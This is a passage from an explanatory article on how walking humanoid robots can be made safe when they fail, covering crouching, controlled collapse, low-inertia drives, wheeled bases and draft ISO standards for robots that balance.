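When a robot loses power, its knees and hips usually fold rather than letting it fall like a stiff pole, and friction in the gears absorbs some of the energy. Prather and Keller expect a machine of more than 60 kilograms to "tumble or slump" after a catastrophic failure and trap whatever is underneath. A 66-kilogram robot lying still can press on a trapped person with several hundred newtons, and it cannot get up if its motors are off.

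### Finding a safe state

A safe state is the condition a safety system puts a machine into when something goes wrong. For an arm, this usually means turning the motors off and the brakes on. Whether a mobile robot can do the same depends on its support polygon, the area on the floor enclosed by its points of contact. A robot can stay upright without balancing if its centre of mass is above this area. A wide wheeled base keeps it there nearly all the time, but a walking humanoid's centre of mass regularly moves outside its support polygon.

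Brakes therefore cannot make a walking robot safe. If they lock every joint in the middle of a step, the robot goes rigid on one foot and topples, whereas safe torque off lets its legs fold.

The robot could instead keep its motors on and continue balancing, which is the gentlest response when the planner has failed but the legs still work. But the balance controller then becomes part of the safety function, and if it is a learned policy, as in Figure's Helix 02, it is as hard to assess as a learned planner. A company could keep a simpler controller in reserve for stopping, but that controller would have to take over from whatever posture the learned policy had left the robot in.

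In the stiff-pole model, a falling robot hits the floor about 0.75 seconds after it reaches a tilt of 10 degrees. A policy that replans every 0.4 seconds can make only one or two new plans before impact.

Digit, a warehouse humanoid made by the American company Agility Robotics, crouches when a person approaches. It makes sense to crouch before anything fails, while the legs still work. If the average humanoid lowers its centre of mass to 30 centimetres, a later fall can release at most 194 joules instead of 528. The motors have to absorb the difference as they lower the body, which averages about 330 watts if it takes a second. Once the robot is low and its weight is well inside its support polygon, it can switch off with much less risk.

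The robot has to detect an approaching person early enough to finish crouching before they are within reach of a fall. If the crouch takes 1.5 seconds and the person walks at 1.4 metres per second, they cover 2.1 metres in that time. A falling robot can reach another 1.6 metres, so it has to detect the person at least 3.7 metres away, plus an allowance for the sensor's delay. This is feasible in a warehouse with long aisles, but in a kitchen people would be so close so often that the robot would spend most of the day crouching. Agility's robots at one auto-parts factory already work inside a Plexiglas cage, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mint republished in 2026.

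The German company Neura Robotics plans for failures that happen too suddenly for a robot to crouch. Its founder, David Reger, told the Journal that if the company's two-legged 4NE1 detects a problem, such as a knee that stops responding, it first tries to recover its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself "like an imploding building". This is safer than toppling for people a metre or two away, because it keeps the 80-kilogram robot from falling on them. It doesn't protect a child or pet at the robot's feet, and it depends on the remaining joints folding in the right order.

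Motors can slow a collapse even without power. If a circuit connects a motor's windings to one another, turning the motor generates a current that resists the movement, and the resistance increases with speed. A robot with such circuits in its legs would sink instead of dropping, though the circuits could not hold it up. A broken gear or a snapped cable would leave that joint with no resistance.

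The Norwegian-American company 1X tries to reduce the energy in the robot itself. Its home humanoid NEO uses low-energy tendon drives, in which motors move the joints by pulling on cords. One possible advantage is a lower gear ratio. The spinning part of a motor adds to the inertia of the limb in proportion to the square of that ratio:

added inertia = rotor inertia × (gear ratio)²

A rotor with an inertia of 0.00005 kilogram metres squared (a made-up value) adds 0.5 kilogram metres squared at the joint through a 100:1 gear, but only 0.005 through a 10:1 drive. The larger figure is more than the inertia of the forearm and payload in the worked example. The DLR tests suggest that the added inertia matters little in the first peak of a hard blow. It matters more when the limb traps someone, because the rotor's energy must also be absorbed.

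A robot with low-energy arms can still fall on somebody. Lower total weight helps, since halving the mass halves the energy of the fall. Soft coverings help with minor contacts, and Prather and Keller name 1X as one of only two makers that do not cover their humanoids in hard metal, carbon fibre or hard plastic. Mondaq reports that 1X's NEO works on its own roughly 60–70% of the time and that a person wearing a headset controls it remotely for the rest. Limits in the drives help here too, because they apply to the operator's mistakes as well as the learned controller's.

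Other companies avoid legs. Dexmate, a Californian maker, puts the battery and electronics in a wheeled base, and its co-founder Yuzhe Qin told the Journal that the robot "will not fall". That may be too strong, since a wheeled robot can tip if it holds a heavy load at the end of a long arm or if a wheel goes over the edge of a step. But switching off its motors is not dangerous in itself, so most of what engineers know about stopping robot arms still applies. A wheeled base is probably the best choice for a warehouse with flat floors. Stairs and rough ground are the main reasons to accept the risks of legs.

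Makers are also adding safety computers, such as Nvidia's new system for humanoids, which interprets sensor data and decides whether the robot should stop. Amit Goel, who directs robotics work at Nvidia, says that the "safety brain" and the "functional brain" need to communicate often. A humanoid probably needs this communication, because the right way to stop depends on what the legs are doing at that moment. But it also gives a fault in the ordinary software more ways to affect the safety system than a plain torque limit would.

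### Standards for robots that balance

ISO has been working on a safety standard for robots of this kind, ISO/CD 25785-1. In mid-2026 it listed the document as a committee draft, an early stage at which committee members comment on the text. The Journal reports that the expert panel expects to publish a standard by mid-2028.

The draft covers industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", which need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It applies regardless of the number of legs, wheels or arms, so it includes four-legged robots and balancing wheeled robots as well as humanoids, but would exclude a humanoid on a stable wheeled base. This is a good scope because it is based on the hazard rather than on whether the machine resembles a person.

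Part 1 covers the robot, and Part 2 will cover how companies integrate such robots into their workplaces. A robot that meets Part 1 may still be unsafe in a particular warehouse, because the load and the floor affect whether it falls.

The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and it does not cover robots whose speed and direction an operator fully controls. It would not have applied to two widely shared incidents from 2026, because both happened among the public. According to the Journal, one humanoid danced uncontrollably at a restaurant and another kicked a small child during a performance in China. The newspaper gives no cause for either incident, so it is unclear whether learned policies were at fault. Humanoid makers told the Journal that they knew of no one seriously hurt or killed by their robots.

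For robots outside industry, ISO points to ISO 13482, a standard first published in 2014 for personal care robots such as mobile servants and machines that physically assist people. Unlike ISO 10218, it gives makers of home robots a safety standard written for robots that share space with untrained people. Prather and Keller list it for six of the nine uses they examine, including reception work, outdoor delivery, help at home and care for elderly people, but they think it needs additions in every case.

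Their main finding is that most existing standards assume a robot that is fixed or stable when it stands still. They identify three gaps:

- a shared way to classify robots, so that a standard can state which requirements apply to which machine
- tests of stability in changing surroundings, which they consider the most urgent need
- guidance on physical and psychological interaction with different groups of people

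They propose that ASTM, a standards body known for test methods, develop the tests, while IEEE works on performance measures and ISO sets the safety thresholds. They also suggest classifying robots partly by what a robot does when someone presses its emergency stop. That would be useful on a data sheet, since "stops" could mean that a robot freezes, crouches or falls over.

The study is less convincing where it assigns risks to particular uses. It warns that a falling humanoid could trap toddlers and elderly people, yet the main risks it lists for general home assistants are privacy, cybersecurity, overreliance and trouble with clutter, and falling should be among them. For warehouses and factories, it recommends extending ISO 10218 and ISO/TS 15066. The force limits in those standards were designed for contact with a robot that stays upright, and lowering contact forces at the hand would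 not make a 528-joule fall safer.

It also notes that helping an elderly person out of bed is beyond the current collaborative standard. This may be the hardest case for joint limits, because the robot needs enough torque to support much of a person's weight, its arms have to stay in contact throughout, and if it loses its balance the person falls with it. A low force limit or a quick crouch wouldn't much help someone the robot is holding. A hoist or a robot on a wide wheeled base would be a better choice until makers can show that a legged robot almost never falls.

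Companies are selling and testing humanoids before the standards are finished. Mondaq reports that 1X sells NEO for $20,000, or $499 a month, that Unitree sells a smaller humanoid for $4,900, and that Figure began testing its third model in homes in late 2025. The article argues that no coherent American regulatory framework governs such products. Makers may therefore face their first serious scrutiny in product-liability cases, over whether they warned buyers about when a robot might topple or grip too hard.
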